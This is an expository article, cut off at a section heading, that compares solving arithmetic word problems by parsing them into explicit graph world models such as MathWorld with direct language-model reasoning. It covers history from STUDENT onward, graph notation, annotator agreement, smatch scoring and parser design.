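# Solving word problems by parsing them into explicit world models, compared with direct language-model reasoning

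## Word problems and two ways for a machine to solve them

A word problem is a short text that describes a situation with quantities and asks a numerical question about it. Schools use word problems to teach arithmetic. Researchers have used them since the 1960s to study how a machine can get from ordinary language to a calculation (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Foundation of Intelligence*). Today the two main methods are to have a program turn the text into an explicit structure and compute the answer from it, or to have a language model (a neural network that generates text) write the answer directly.

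*World Models for Math Story Problems* (Opedal, Stoehr and colleagues, 2023) includes this problem: Will has 83 dollars and spends 47 on a game. How many 4-dollar toys can he buy with the rest?

Opedal and colleagues represent the situation as a graph, in a notation they call MathWorld. The nodes are containers, each recording who holds how much of what. Will holds 83 dollars at the start, then an unknown amount x1, and could end up with an unknown number of toys x2. The edges are relations between these quantities. A transfer takes 47 dollars from Will, and a rate of 4 dollars per toy connects his remaining money to the toys. The graph also has a reference variable, the unknown to solve for, which here is x2. Two equations follow from the graph, and an ordinary program can solve them. A language model given the same text might instead write a few lines of reasoning.

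| By way of the graph | By written reasoning |
|---|---|
| x1 = 83 − 47 | After buying the game, Will has 83 − 47 = 36 dollars. |
| x2 = x1 / 4 | Each toy costs 4 dollars, and 36 / 4 = 9. |
| x2 = 9 | He can buy 9 toys. |

### The terms

Semantic parsing is the translation of text into a formal structure that a program can process. The structure in the left-hand column comes from a world model, which here means only the explicit graph, which a person can print out and read. Elsewhere in AI research, the term can mean a representation hidden inside a neural network.

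The parser produces the graph from the text. The solver, which Opedal and colleagues call the "reasoner", is the deterministic program that computes the answer from the graph. Some papers use "solver" for a language model that answers on its own, which can be confusing because the parser today is usually a language model too.

Direct prompting means asking a language model for the answer, with or without written reasoning. Reasoning that the model writes before its answer, as in the right-hand column, is called a chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outcomes) to write a long chain of thought before it answers, whether or not the user asks for one.

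### Why the two routes could differ

The solver of Opedal and colleagues extracts every equation that the graph implies, then solves for the reference variable with a recursive algorithm. The same graph gives the same number every time, and 83 − 47 never comes out as 46, so any error must come from the parse. If the parser records the 47 dollars as money that Will gains, the solver adds where it should subtract, divides 130 by 4, and returns 32.5 toys. If the graph is right except that the reference variable points to x1, the solver returns 36, the number of dollars Will has left, instead of the number of toys. It can't catch either mistake because it works only from the graph, not the text. Opedal and colleagues note that the parser has to get every sentence right, join the pieces properly and pick out the right unknown, and that one mistake anywhere can make the answer wrong.

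In direct prompting, a model interprets the problem and calculates the answer in the same text. To write "Will has 83 − 47 = 36 dollars", it must interpret the word "spends" and do a subtraction. Either step can fail, and a reader cannot tell from a wrong final number alone which one did. However, a model that still has the story in its input can reread it when a result looks absurd, such as 32.5 toys. Prose can also express anything in the problem, including details that a graph's notation may not cover.

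On this reasoning alone, the graph route should do best where the language is plain and the arithmetic is long, and direct prompting where the wording is the hard part. Whether that holds in practice depends on how good parsers are and how often language models now make arithmetic errors, both of which have changed a great deal.

### From STUDENT to prompted language models

Parsing first and calculating afterwards is the older idea. Bobrow's MIT doctoral thesis, *Natural Language Input for a Computer Problem Solving System* (1964), described STUDENT, a program that turned algebra problems written in a restricted subset of English into simultaneous equations. In one of these problems, the task is to find how many customers Tom gets if he runs 45 advertisements and the number of customers is twice the square of 20 per cent of the number of advertisements.

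STUDENT first made fixed substitutions, such as replacing "twice" with "2 times". It then tagged words by their function, marking "times" and "percent" as operators and "what" as a question word. Next, it used pattern matching to split long sentences into short ones, which Bobrow called kernel sentences. If a sentence began with "if" and later had a comma followed by a question word, the program split it at the comma. It also split sentences at a comma followed by "and". These rules split Tom's problem into three kernel sentences, each with a single "is".

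The step from there to algebra was short. Each "is" became an equals sign between the phrase before it and the phrase after it. Operators inside a phrase became arithmetic, in a set order of precedence, and any string of words left over became the name of a variable. Norvig (1991), in *Code from Paradigms of AI Programming*, rebuilt the program, and for a slightly shorter wording of the problem the rebuilt version prints three equations:

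- customers = 2 × (20/100 × advertisements) × (20/100 × advertisements)
- advertisements = 45
- what = customers

Twenty per cent of 45 is 9, the square of 9 is 81, and twice that is 162.

STUDENT treated each distinct string of words as a separate variable. When its equations were not enough to solve a problem, it looked for phrases that might name the same thing and searched a store of general facts, such as distance equals speed times time. If that failed too, it asked the user. In one exchange, the problem gave a ship's gross weight as 20,000 tons and its net weight as 15,000, and asked for the weight of the cargo. STUDENT had no equation relating the three. The user typed that the cargo's weight was the difference between the other two, and the program answered 5,000 tons. It also printed the assumptions it had made, for example that "net weight" and "its net weight" were the same quantity,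 so a reader in 1964 could see how it had interpreted the text.

STUDENT's interpretation was often fragile. It treated Bobrow's example phrase "the number of times I went to the movies" as a multiplication because it always read "times" as an operator. Charniak (1968), in *CARPS, a Program Which Solves Calculus Word Problems*, described a fault that better patterns would not have fixed. In his example, a car runs 15 miles to the gallon, Boston is 250 miles from New York, and the question is how much gas a trip between the two cities takes. STUDENT answered 16.66 gallons, and Charniak observed that it would have given the same answer if the question had been about a trip between Paris and Peking.

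The cause was a rule for matching variables. The program's stored equation included the phrase "number of gallons of gas used", and the rule matched it to any longer phrase in the problem that contained it, so the cities at either end of the trip made no difference. The algebra was sound, but the program had no representation of a trip. Charniak also noted that a sentence about a ship travelling east gives information but no equation, and that STUDENT had nowhere to store it. His own program, CARPS, solved calculus problems about rates of change. It kept a tree of facts about each object alongside its equations, which took it a good part of the way from a list of equations to a world model.

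Psychologists were meanwhile proposing that people solve word problems through a model of the situation. In *Comprehending Word Arithmetic Problems*, Kintsch (1983) reported work with James Greeno on a theory in which the reader breaks the sentences into simple propositions, called the text base, and in parallel builds a "problem representation" that is used for the arithmetic. Suppose Joe has 3 marbles, Tom gives him 5 more, and the question is how many Joe has now. The first sentence creates a set of 3 marbles that belongs to Joe but has no role yet. "Gives" creates a transfer set of 5, and a transfer requires a starting set and a result set. Joe's 3 marbles become the starting set, the question supplies the result set, and the completed pattern triggers an addition.

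The text base can contain details that are irrelevant to the problem representation and lack relations that belong in it. If Tom's marbles are blue, the text base records the colour, but the problem representation does not change. If Joe has 3 marbles, Tom has 5, and the question is how many they have altogether, the reader has to infer that the two sets are parts of a whole, which no sentence states. Kintsch adds that the conventions of word problems license this inference, though logic does not require it. A parser that copies only the explicit content of the text will miss such relations.

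Kintsch and Greeno published the theory in 1985, and Fletcher, in *Understanding and solving arithmetic word problems*, turned it into a program that simulates third-grade children. Some of the best support for the theory comes from children's mistakes. Cummins, Kintsch and colleagues (1988), in *The role of understanding in solving word problems*, had children recall problems and make up questions for unfinished ones. They found that wrong answers tended to be correct solutions to the problems as the children had misunderstood them. The graph route also fails by calculating correctly from a misread problem.

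The theory is less secure as an account of what all people do. *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems* cites results suggesting that building a model of the situation matters less for practised solvers, who may recognise a familiar type of one-step problem and apply the usual operation. *Can't help processing numbers with text* reports eye-tracking evidence that people process the text and the numbers together, whereas in the 1985 theory one follows the other. The psychology therefore gives a reason to try explicit models in machines, but it does not establish that good solvers need them.

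In 2014, Hosseini and colleagues built a working solver that used containers. Their program tracked who held what through the story. It relied heavily on sorting verbs into categories, because "gave" and "found" change a person's holdings in opposite directions. It built its containers using rules of syntax and handled only transfers, so it could add and subtract but could not solve Will's problem, which requires division. Opedal and colleagues kept the containers and added more kinds of relation. They also built a rule-based system modeled on the 2014 solver and tested it on more varied problems, but it solved almost none of them.

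Most of the field had adopted a different approach by then. In *Why are NLP Models Fumbling at Elementary Math?*, Sundaram, Gurajada and colleagues (2022) describe how researchers moved from hand-written rules to statistical methods that scored candidate equations, starting in 2014, and then to neural networks that translated word problems into equations. For Will's problem, such a network would output (83 − 47) / 4. A calculator can evaluate that without error, so the arithmetic is as reliable as in the graph route. But the equation leaves out Will, his money and the toys, so a reader has to go back to the text to see why 47 is subtracted from 83. Sundaram and colleagues also note that two problems can look almost alike but need quite different mathematics, which can mislead any system that learns from wording.

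Large language models changed the form of the output again. Huang and colleagues note that earlier networks produced bare expressions, while language models often produce a rationale, which mixes the calculation with sentences that explain it, as in the right-hand column of the table above. A language model can also write a graph if the prompt contains examples of graphs, and Opedal and colleagues used a language model as their parser. A comparison of the two approaches may therefore use the same model for both, with the model writing a graph in one case and an answer in the other.

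### The test sets and the questions

Much of the evidence on arithmetic comes from five public collections of problems.

- **MAWPS** pools several older sets, including the one that Hosseini and colleagues made for their solver. Sundaram and colleagues put its size at 3,320 problems.
- **ASDiv** offers more variety in its wording and in the mathematical ideas it covers. Studies often use only its arithmetic part, ASDiv-A.
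- **SVAMP** is a challenge set. Its makers varied existing problems in order to catch systems that rely on superficial cues.
- **GSM8K** has about 8,500 grade-school problems, which take more steps than those in the older sets. Opedal and colleagues considered it for their collection of hand-made graphs and left it out, because their annotators could not draw graphs for its problems reliably.
- **MGSM** consists of 250 problems from GSM8K that human translators put into ten other languages.

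The two routes can be compared by how often they give the right answer, how they fail, and how easily a reader can check their work. Leading language models now answer nearly all short problems of this kind correctly without a graph, so comparing accuracy depends more on harder or altered problems than on the standard sets. Failures differ in whether the mistake lies in the reading or the calculation, and in whether it produces an error message or a plausible wrong number. A reader who has learned the graph notation can compare each container and relation with the sentence it came from. A chain of thought can be read without learning any notation, but it is useful as a check only if the answer depended on the steps the model wrote down.

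## Choosing what the graph records

The solver works only from the graph, so any information the notation can't represent is lost before the calculation starts. The graph could record little more than the calculation to perform, or it could give a full logical description of the story. MathWorld falls between the two and is small enough to describe completely.

### Containers

Every MathWorld container has a label, an entity and a quantity. The label is the possessor, such as Will, or "World" when the text names no possessor. The entity is the thing possessed. The quantity is a positive number, or a variable such as x1 when the text does not give the number. A container can also have a unit or an attribute that narrows the entity, such as "blue" in "blue shirts". Mass nouns require a unit, so the container for Will's 83 dollars has money as its entity and the dollar as its unit.

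A container is identified by its structure, which is everything in it except the quantity. When the text mentions Will's dollars again, the program that assembles the graph looks for an existing container with the same structure and takes the most recent one if it finds several. The graph stores entities, attributes and units in their dictionary forms so that "apples" and "apple" match. Labels stay as written in the text because "friend" and "friends" can be different possessors.

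The graph grows one sentence at a time. If a sentence describes a friend group with 5 football players and 3 tennis players, it adds two containers, which the parser writes as two lines of text:

- container(friend group, 5, player, football, none)
- container(friend group, 3, player, tennis, none)

Each container has slots for a label, quantity, entity, attribute and unit. The question comes last, and the rest of the graph should not depend on it, so a number irrelevant to the question still gets a container. The extra container doesn't affect the answer, because the solver only follows equations that lead to the reference variable.

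### Four relations and their equations

A relation is an arrow from one container to another, and its direction affects the equation.

| Relation | The arrow runs from | to | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | a holding before the event | the same holding after it | before + amount = after (recipient), or before − amount = after (sender) |
| Rate | the quantity being shared out | the quantity it is shared among | source / rate = target |
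| Comparison | the quantity used as the baseline | the quantity compared with it | source + difference = target, or source × factor = target |
| Part-whole | each part | the whole | sum of the parts = whole |

Suppose Alice has 7 apples, Bob has 4, and Alice gives Bob 3. MathWorld needs two transfer arrows for this gift because it changes two holdings. Each arrow shows one holding changing over time and can only connect containers with the same structure. One runs from Alice's 7 apples to her later number, x1, and the other from Bob's 4 apples to his later number, x2. Both carry the same properties: 3 apples, sender Alice, recipient Bob. Alice's arrow gives 7 − 3 = x1 and Bob's gives 4 + 3 = x2. If the question is how many apples Bob has now, the reference variable is x2 and the answer is 7. If Alice had eaten the 3 apples, one arrow would have been enough, because nobody would have received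 them.

The parser writes the gift as a single line containing both names, and the program expands that line into two arrows. Transfers can also follow one another. In another of Opedal and colleagues' examples, a school cafeteria has 14 apples, uses 13 and buys 49, which gives 14 − 13 = x1 and x1 + 49 = x2.

Suppose the city of Lansing has 25 elementary schools with 247 students in each. The graph records this rate as an arrow from the container of students, x1, to the container of schools, because the rate is students per school. The equation is x1 / 25 = 247, so there are 6,175 students. If the arrow were reversed, the solver would divide 25 by 247 and return about 0.1 students.

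James has 232 balloons and Amy has 101, and the question is how many more James has. Adding the difference to Amy's balloons gives James's, so the arrow runs from Amy to James, and the equation is 101 + x1 = 232. The answer, 131, is a property of the arrow, so a reference variable can point to a relation as well as a container.

A part-whole relation is an arrow from the part to the whole. It has no properties of its own, and a single arrow doesn't yield an equation. For example, if Gavin has 23 shirts, of which 6 are blue and the rest are green, one arrow runs from the blue shirts to all the shirts and another from the green shirts. Together they give 6 + x1 = 23, where x1 is the number of green shirts, so Gavin has 17 green shirts.

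### Faithful, complete and correct

Opedal and colleagues call a graph faithful if it represents the meaning of the text, as far as MathWorld can express it. A graph is complete if the solver can compute the reference variable from its equations. A complete graph is correct if that value is the right answer.

A graph can give the right answer without being faithful to the text. If the parser records that Bob receives 3 apples but leaves out Alice as the sender, Bob still ends up with 7, but Alice also keeps all of hers, so the same graph would give a wrong answer to a question about Alice. A right answer is therefore weak evidence that the parser represented the whole text correctly.

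A faithful graph can also be incomplete. A problem might give the numbers of tables and chairs and ask for the amount of furniture. No sentence states that tables and chairs are furniture, so a graph of the explicit content has no part-whole arrows and no equation for the total. Kintsch had found the same gap between the text and the reader's model of the problem. Opedal and colleagues told their annotators to record only what the text made explicit, so some of the hand-made graphs are incomplete.

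### Other things a parser could write

Gavin's shirts look quite different in other notations.

| Target | Gavin's shirts | What chooses subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Bare equation | x = 23 − 6 | Parser |
| Expression tree | A minus sign with two branches, 23 and 6 | Parser |
| Python program | total = 23; blue = 6; green = total − blue | Parser |
| Computation graph | Nodes for 23 and 6, leading to a subtraction node | Parser |
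| MathWorld graph | Blue shirts (6) and green shirts (x1) are the parts of all shirts (23) | Solver |
| First-order logic | A set of 23 shirts divides into 6 blue ones and a separate set of green ones | Solver |

The bare equation is the shortest representation and loses the most information. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) includes a failure by LaMDA, an early Google language model. In the problem, Mike plays ping-pong for 40 minutes, scores 4 points in the first 20 and scores 25 per cent more points in the second 20. Asked to write only an equation before the answer, the model wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 and gave the total as 6. It had added a quarter of the 20 minutes to the 4 points. The equation actually equals 9, which is the right answer, so a calculator would have hidden the misreading. The equation doesn't record that the 4 is in points and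 the 20 is in minutes. MathWorld would put them in containers with different entities, which a transfer cannot connect.

Equations are also hard to write in one go. In the same work, asking for an equation first helped on sets of short problems such as MAWPS and SVAMP, but made little difference on GSM8K. *Solving Math Word Problems by Combining Language Models With Symbolic Solvers* (He-Yueya, Poesia and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of getting equations from Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. In one example, Mario and Luigi have 10 years of soccer experience between them, and Luigi has 3 more than Mario. The one-step version gives only a = (10 − 3) / 2. The step-by-step version names each quantity in its own sentence, then gives a + b = 10 and b = a + 3. A program solved the equations in both cases, and Codex got 57.5 per cent of GSM8K problems right with the one-step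 version and 66.0 per cent with the step-by-step version.

An expression tree holds the same information as an equation with brackets. For Will's toys, the division is at the top, with 4 on one branch and the subtraction 83 − 47 on the other. The tree shows which numbers are combined first, but not what each number represents.

A Python program does better because its variables can have names like "money_left" that help the reader. The interpreter attaches no meaning to these names, so a program that adds minutes to points runs without an error.

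A computation graph represents the program as a diagram in which arrows pass results from one operation to the next. *DAGGER* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar, 2026) trained models to write graphs that mark one node as the final result and flag whether each node is a distractor.

First-order logic, which has variables, "and", "not", "for every" and "there exists", can express far more than MathWorld. Opedal and colleagues give a procedure that turns any MathWorld graph into a logical formula. In the formula for Lansing, the students form a set that divides into non-overlapping groups of 247, with as many groups as there are schools. This spells out what "rate" means, which the arrow leaves implicit. But the formulas are much longer than the graphs, and the parser could get each extra condition wrong. James and Amy's balloons need two containers and one arrow in MathWorld, but six variables and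 more than ten conditions in logic, including one that both counts hold at the same time.

### Who chooses the operations

Gavin's problem describes a whole and its parts, with no explicit subtraction. The MathWorld graph records the same whole and parts, and the solver finds the subtraction by rearranging 6 + x1 = 23. A parser that writes Python has to determine that the green shirts are the total minus the blue ones before it can write the line, which leaves the interpreter only 23 − 6 to compute. This moves part of the reasoning from the solver into the parse, where a mistake is harder to see.

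*SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into parsing the text, planning the steps and executing them. In a chain of thought, the language model does all three. When the model writes a program, it parses and plans, and an interpreter executes the steps. When it writes a declarative specification, which is a list of facts and equations that doesn't set the order of calculation, the model only parses, and a solver plans and executes.

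How much this matters depends on where the unknown is. In one of He-Yueya and colleagues' examples, Bob tells Alice that if she gives him 3 apples and then takes half of his apples away, he will have 13 left. The problem asks how many he has now. When asked for a program, Codex tried to work backwards from 13 and wrote (13 + 3) × 2, which is 32. The correct order is to double 13 and then subtract 3, which gives 23. When asked for equations, Codex could follow the order of the story. It used a for the number of apples Bob has now and wrote c = a + 3, d = c / 2 and d = 13. A solver then computed a = 23. Ordinary Python can't do this, because a line like c = a + 3 is an instruction that fails if a has no value yet.

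He-Yueya and colleagues collected 222 problems from algebra textbooks, where the unknown often comes early. Codex solved 76.3 per cent of them by writing equations and 56.2 per cent by writing programs. On GSM8K, programs did slightly better, solving 73.3 per cent against 69.4 per cent for equations. Ye and colleagues, also using Codex, found a similar pattern when they compared programs with specifications. Programs solved 72.7 per cent of GSM8K and specifications 71.8 per cent, but on a subset of problems whose written solutions use systems of equations, specifications solved 69.4 per cent and programs 43.4 per cent.

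The near-tie on GSM8K makes sense because a typical story gives every number before it is needed. In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, He and Wang (2025) print two solutions by OpenAI's GPT-4o to a problem about a program with 531,811 downloads in its first month, three times as many in the second, and 30 per cent fewer in the third than in the second. One solution is in Python and the other is in Prolog, a language for stating facts and rules, but they match line for line. Because the numbers already come in order, listing the facts is the same as listing the steps, and the solver has no planning to do.

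Better models have also narrowed the gap on arithmetic. He and Wang report that models asked for code without an example tend to write step-by-step programs and often skip steps. They tried adding one worked example in the declarative style. The fairest arithmetic test of this is GSM-Reversed, which gives the answer to a GSM8K problem and asks for a hidden number from the original. With GPT-4o writing Python, the example made almost no difference on GSM-Reversed, where the score was 87.6 per cent without it and 87.5 with it. On GSM-Hard, which uses GSM8K problems with much larger numbers, the Python score fell from 75.7 to 72.6 with the example.

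Prolog scores rose from 76.2 to 87.8 per cent on GSM-Reversed and from 71.3 to 78.0 per cent on GSM-Hard. Some of this gain probably came only from better syntax. On GSM-Hard, the example raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 49 to 73 per cent, but much of that lead disappeared once the model could retry code that would not run.

The results were different for zebra puzzles, which are logic puzzles where clues determine who lives in which house. In He and Wang's tests, the declarative example raised GPT-4o's average on these puzzles from 38.1 to 71.7 per cent in Python. Zebra puzzles require a search through many combinations, which few school word problems do. Leaving the operations to the solver is therefore a good idea in principle, but it has become less useful for arithmetic as models have become better at planning.

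These experiments compared programs with equations or constraints, and none of them used containers. They support leaving the planning to a solver, but they don't show that recording possessors and units helps. MathWorld also leaves some of the reasoning to the parser, which has to decide that "gives" is a transfer, that "the rest" implies a part and a whole, and which way each arrow points. Choosing part-whole is close to choosing addition. The solver then does the rearranging.

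The choice of notation can affect results even when both candidates are declarative. In *Making LLMs Reason?* (Beiser and Penz, 2025), language models translated logic puzzles into two formal languages, and accuracy differed by up to 53 percentage points between the two. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (Beiser, Penz and Musliu, 2025) extended the comparison to four languages and seven models. The choice of language again affected both whether the output was well formed and whether it had the right meaning. This evidence is not from arithmetic, but it is a reason to treat any score for the graph route as specific to one parser and one notation.

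### What MathWorld leaves out

MathWorld covers problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It has no negation or inequalities, so it cannot record that a bus holds at most 40 people. It also cannot relate one relation to another. "Alice gave Bob twice as many apples as she gave Carol" compares two transfers, but a comparison arrow can only connect containers. Most chains of possession cannot be represented either, such as Opedal and colleagues' example of a house that has a shelf that has a book that has 200 pages.

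Annotators can sometimes get round these limits. In one problem in the corpus, a baker makes 43 cakes and 114 pastries and sells 78 cakes and 154 pastries, and the question is how many more pastries than cakes he sold. The graph has a container for "sold cakes", with "sold" as an attribute, instead of representing the sales as transfers. This allows an ordinary comparison. Transfers would also leave the baker with −40 pastries, because he sells more than he made.

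Text that the notation does not cover gets an empty entry. This is harmless for a remark about the weather, but for a condition such as "at most 40 people", the graph can look complete while missing an essential fact. Opedal and colleagues estimate that coverage of school word problems is high, which is plausible for the short problems in their corpus. Their annotated problems are all in English, though they expect the notation to work for other languages.

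### Two graphs for one text

Some texts have more than one faithful graph. In one problem, James eats 22 carrot sticks before dinner and 15 after, and the question is how many he ate.

A parser can treat each act of eating as a transfer. James starts with an unknown number of carrot sticks, loses 22, then loses 15, and is left with another unknown number. The reference variable is the number he started with, which the solver cannot find because the text does not give the number left over. If one assumes that James finished his carrot sticks, the last container holds 0 and the answer is 37, but the text does not support that assumption. The parser can also treat the 22 and the 15 as two parts of everything he ate, which gives 22 + 15 = x1 directly. Both graphs are faithful, but only the part-whole graph is complete without the extra assumption.

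MathWorld's graph should not depend on the question, but the sensible way for the parser to choose between these readings is to use the question. If the question had been how many carrot sticks James had left, the transfers would have been the natural choice.

Opedal and colleagues call this structural ambiguity and distinguish it from ambiguity in the properties. "Carrot sticks" can be an entity, carrots measured in sticks, or sticks with the attribute "carrot". The arithmetic is the same for all three, as long as the parser uses one consistently. If its choice changes from one sentence to the next, the containers no longer have the same structure, and the program creates a new container instead of updating the old one. A similar problem arose in STUDENT in 1964 when two phrases referred to the same thing.

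### How far people agree

Opedal and colleagues hired annotators to draw graphs for 1,019 problems: 411 from ASDiv-A, 391 from MAWPS and 217 from SVAMP. The graphs consist of 3,204 pieces, one for each sentence or clause. Two undergraduates from technical universities in India did the final annotation, after training on small batches with discussion between them. The drawing tool hid each question until they had graphed the rest of the problem, so that they would not leave out facts irrelevant to the question.

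Both annotators drew graphs for the same 125 problems. In 107 cases (86%), the two graphs had the same structure, meaning the same arrangement of containers and the same types of relation. In 61 cases (49%), every property matched as well.

Ambiguity explains part of this. Of the 18 problems with different structures, 7 had two legitimate readings, like the carrot sticks, and the other 11 contained mistakes. In the 46 problems with the same structure but different properties, some differences were matters of taste, often about what counted as an attribute, and others were careless mistakes. Comparisons caused the most differences in structure, and rates the most in properties.

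Counting exact matches is harsh, since one stray attribute makes two graphs different. The usual way to give partial credit is smatch, which Cai and Knight (2013), in *Smatch*, devised for Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a general notation that represents the meaning of a sentence as a graph. Smatch breaks each graph into small statements called triples. The graph for "the boy wants to go" has six:

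- there is a wanting, a boy and a going (three triples)
- the boy is the one who wants
- the going is what he wants
- the boy is the one who goes

The graph for "the boy wants the football" has five, because a football does nothing. If one pairs the wanting with the wanting, the boy with the boy, and the going with the football, four triples match. That is 4 out of 5 for the second graph (the precision) and 4 out of 6 for the first (the recall). Smatch combines the two into an F-score:

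F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.80 × 0.67 / (0.80 + 0.67) = 0.73

Node names are arbitrary, so a program has to try different pairings and keep the best score. This example has six possible pairings, and the worst ones score 0. The number of pairings grows so fast with graph size that practical versions search for a good pairing instead of trying them all.

For MathWorld, Opedal and colleagues use two versions of the score. Weak smatch includes triples only for the containers, the relation types and the ends of each arrow, while strong smatch adds every property. Their annotators agreed with each other at 0.97 on the weak version and 0.91 on the strong one. Opedal and colleagues treat these figures as rough upper limits for any parser, and their own parser scored well below them. The limits are probably a little low because some disagreements were plain mistakes,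 mostly by one annotator.

Cai and Knight had four annotators each draw graphs for sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, and agreement scores between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.68 to 0.88. The sentences were up to 54 words long, and AMR has to cover any subject, so MathWorld's simple stories and small notation explain much of why its scores are higher.

A graph with a high smatch score can still be useless. Suppose a parser gets everything right about James and Amy's balloons but reverses the arrow. The equation becomes 232 + x1 = 101, and the answer is −131. Only the two triples for the ends of the arrow are wrong, so strong smatch is still about 0.9. Weak smatch is 1, because without names and numbers, two containers joined by a comparison look the same whichever way the arrow points. The score, as Opedal and colleagues define it, also ignores the reference variable. *Survey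 of Abstract Meaning Representation* (2025) makes a related criticism of smatch in general, that a single number gives little idea of which part of a parse went wrong.

After annotation, Opedal and colleagues ran the solver on every graph and compared the result with the known answer. They corrected the wrong numbers, reversed arrows and missing reference variables they found, and discarded graphs with deeper faults. The finished corpus is cleaner than the agreement figures suggest, but it over-represents problems that people can express in the notation.

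The corpus leaves out GSM8K, and although MathWorld covers many GSM8K problems, some are difficult to represent. In one that Opedal and colleagues adapted, Zack gives 3 friends 20 marbles each and keeps 5, and the question is how many he had at first. The arithmetic is easy (3 × 20 + 5 = 65), but the graph needs a container for Zack's original marbles, which the first sentence does not mention, along with part-whole arrows for the marbles he kept and gave away and a rate of 20 marbles per friend. Another of their hard cases begins with a teacher who distributes 4 candies to 2 students. The graph for this sentence has 8 containers and 6 relations. The text does not say how many candies each student got, so the graph has to represent the students both as a pair and as individuals, before and after the gift.

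## Parsing the text into the graph

Unlike the sentence about the teacher's candies, most sentences in a word problem add one or two pieces to the graph, so MathWorld's procedure parses a problem one clause at a time. A language model translates each clause into a line or two of formal text, and an ordinary program checks those lines and adds them to the graph.

### Splitting the sentences

Opedal and colleagues first split long sentences into independent clauses. They used an existing grammar parser to find each "and" or "but" joining two clauses, split the sentence there, and repeated the process on the pieces. This divided 302 sentences across their three datasets. They also split questions that open with new information. For example, they removed the "if" from "If Alice bought 3 more apples today" to make it a statement, and put the question after it as a separate clause.

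STUDENT made similar cuts in 1964, but it relied on commas. A grammar parser identifies that the "and" in "5 football players and 3 tennis players" joins two nouns, so it leaves the sentence whole. The parser still makes mistakes, such as splitting "Sally picked 7 lemons and Mary picked 9 lemons from the lemon tree" so that only Mary's lemons came from the tree. Opedal and colleagues corrected such cases by hand, which is feasible for a thousand problems but not for a system that has to handle new ones.

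### Writing a logical form for each clause

A clause's logical form consists of the lines the parser writes for it. Each line starts with one of six predicates and fills a fixed list of slots, with "none" wherever a slot does not apply.

| Predicate | Slots, in order |
|---|---|
| container | label, quantity, entity, attribute, unit |
| transfer | recipient, sender, quantity, entity, attribute, unit |
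| rate | label and quantity, then the entity, attribute and unit of the source, then those of the target |
| difference | label of the target, label of the source, quantity, then the entity, attribute and unit of the target, then those of the source |
| explicit | the same slots as difference |
| part | label, entity, attribute and unit of the whole, then the same four for each part |

A comparison is either a "difference", such as "3 more than", or "explicit", such as "3 times as many as". Opedal and colleagues avoided the names "add" and "times" because the operation in the text is often not the one that solves the problem. For example, James has 131 more balloons than Amy, but finding the 131 requires subtraction.

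The relation lines repeat details that the containers already hold. The parser writes each relation line before the program has placed the arrow, so the line has to identify both ends. In the finished graph, a rate arrow needs only its number, because its two ends show what it connects.

### A worked parse

The friend group example can be extended into a whole problem. After the first sentence, "In a friend group there are 5 football players and 3 tennis players," 4 more tennis players join, and the question is how many players are in the friend group now. The first sentence gives the same two containers as before, and the slots in the table determine the other lines.

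First sentence:

- container(friend group, 5, player, football, none)
- container(friend group, 3, player, tennis, none)

Second sentence:

- transfer(friend group, none, 4, player, tennis, none)

Question:

- part(friend group, player, none, none, friend group, player, football, none, friend group, player, tennis, none)

The program turns the first two lines directly into containers. For the transfer, it searches the graph for the friend group's tennis players and finds the container with 3. It then creates a second container with the same structure and an unknown quantity, x1, and draws a transfer arrow between the two. The parser did not have to write the second container, because the text gives no number for it. The arrow represents the equation 3 + 4 = x1.

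The question's line lists a whole and two parts. The program finds one container of football players and two of tennis players, and uses the newer tennis container, whose quantity is x1. It finds no container for players in general, so it creates one with the quantity x2 and draws an arrow to it from each part. The new equation is 5 + x1 = x2. The program takes the reference variable, here x2, from the container or relation that matches the question's logical form. The solver finds that x1 is 7 and x2 is 12.

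A small error in the question's line could prevent an answer. If the parser wrote "tennis player" as the entity and left the attribute empty, the program would find no such container and create a new one, x3. The equation would become 5 + x3 = x2, which has two unknowns. If the parser instead swapped the recipient and the sender in the transfer, the solver would compute 3 − 4 = −1 tennis players and return a total of 4, which looks reasonable.

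Taking the newest match usually works, but no predicate has a slot for time, so "How many tennis players are there now?" and "How many tennis players were there at first?" have the same logical form, and the program would answer 7 to both. The part predicate also has to list all the parts in a single line. Opedal and colleagues found one problem that doesn't fit this format. A woman spends 900 dollars on homeless families, giving 325 to one set and 260 to another, and the question is how much she gave to the last set. The parts appear at different points in the text, so no single clause can supply the whole line.

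### Checking the lines

Before building the graph, the program checks that each line is well formed and discards any that aren't. This stops one malformed line from ruining the parse, but it can also hide an error. If the parser left out a slot in the transfer line above, the program would discard the line, and the solver would return 5 + 3 = 8. Nothing in the graph would show that an event was missing. A safer system would report the discarded line or ask the parser to write it again.

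Opedal and colleagues also suggest checking that every word in a logical form appears in the problem, apart from special words such as "none" and "world". This would catch added entities, such as basketball players in a problem that doesn't mention them. They call the check weak, and it would need exceptions because a container for 40 minutes has time as its entity, but problems about time seldom contain the word "time".

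### What the parser may look at

Let s1 to sn be the sentences of the problem s, and m1 to mn their logical forms. Opedal and colleagues write the probability of a whole parse as a product with one factor per sentence:

p(m1, …, mn | s) = p(m1 | s1) × p(m2 | s1, s2) × … × p(mn | s1, …, sn)

Without independence assumptions, the factor for sentence i would depend on every sentence in the problem and on all the logical forms already written. Opedal and colleagues simplify it by assuming that a logical form does not depend on later sentences, which removes everything after si. They also assume that logical forms do not depend on one another, which removes m1 to mi−1. The earlier sentences stay because the parser needs them to work out who "he" is, or that "6 are blue" refers to shirts.

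The first assumption stops the parser from using the question to interpret the story. This fits MathWorld's principle that the graph should not depend on the question, but in the problem about James's carrot sticks, the parser needs the question to choose between transfers and parts.

Under the second assumption, the parser can't check how it described something earlier, so mismatched containers are more likely. If two readings of "carrot sticks" were equally likely and the parser sampled one independently for each of two sentences, the descriptions would agree half the time.

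A parser that reads the whole problem before writing anything needs neither assumption. These assumptions were more useful when models were weaker, because they turn one long translation into several short ones.

### The experiment of January 2023

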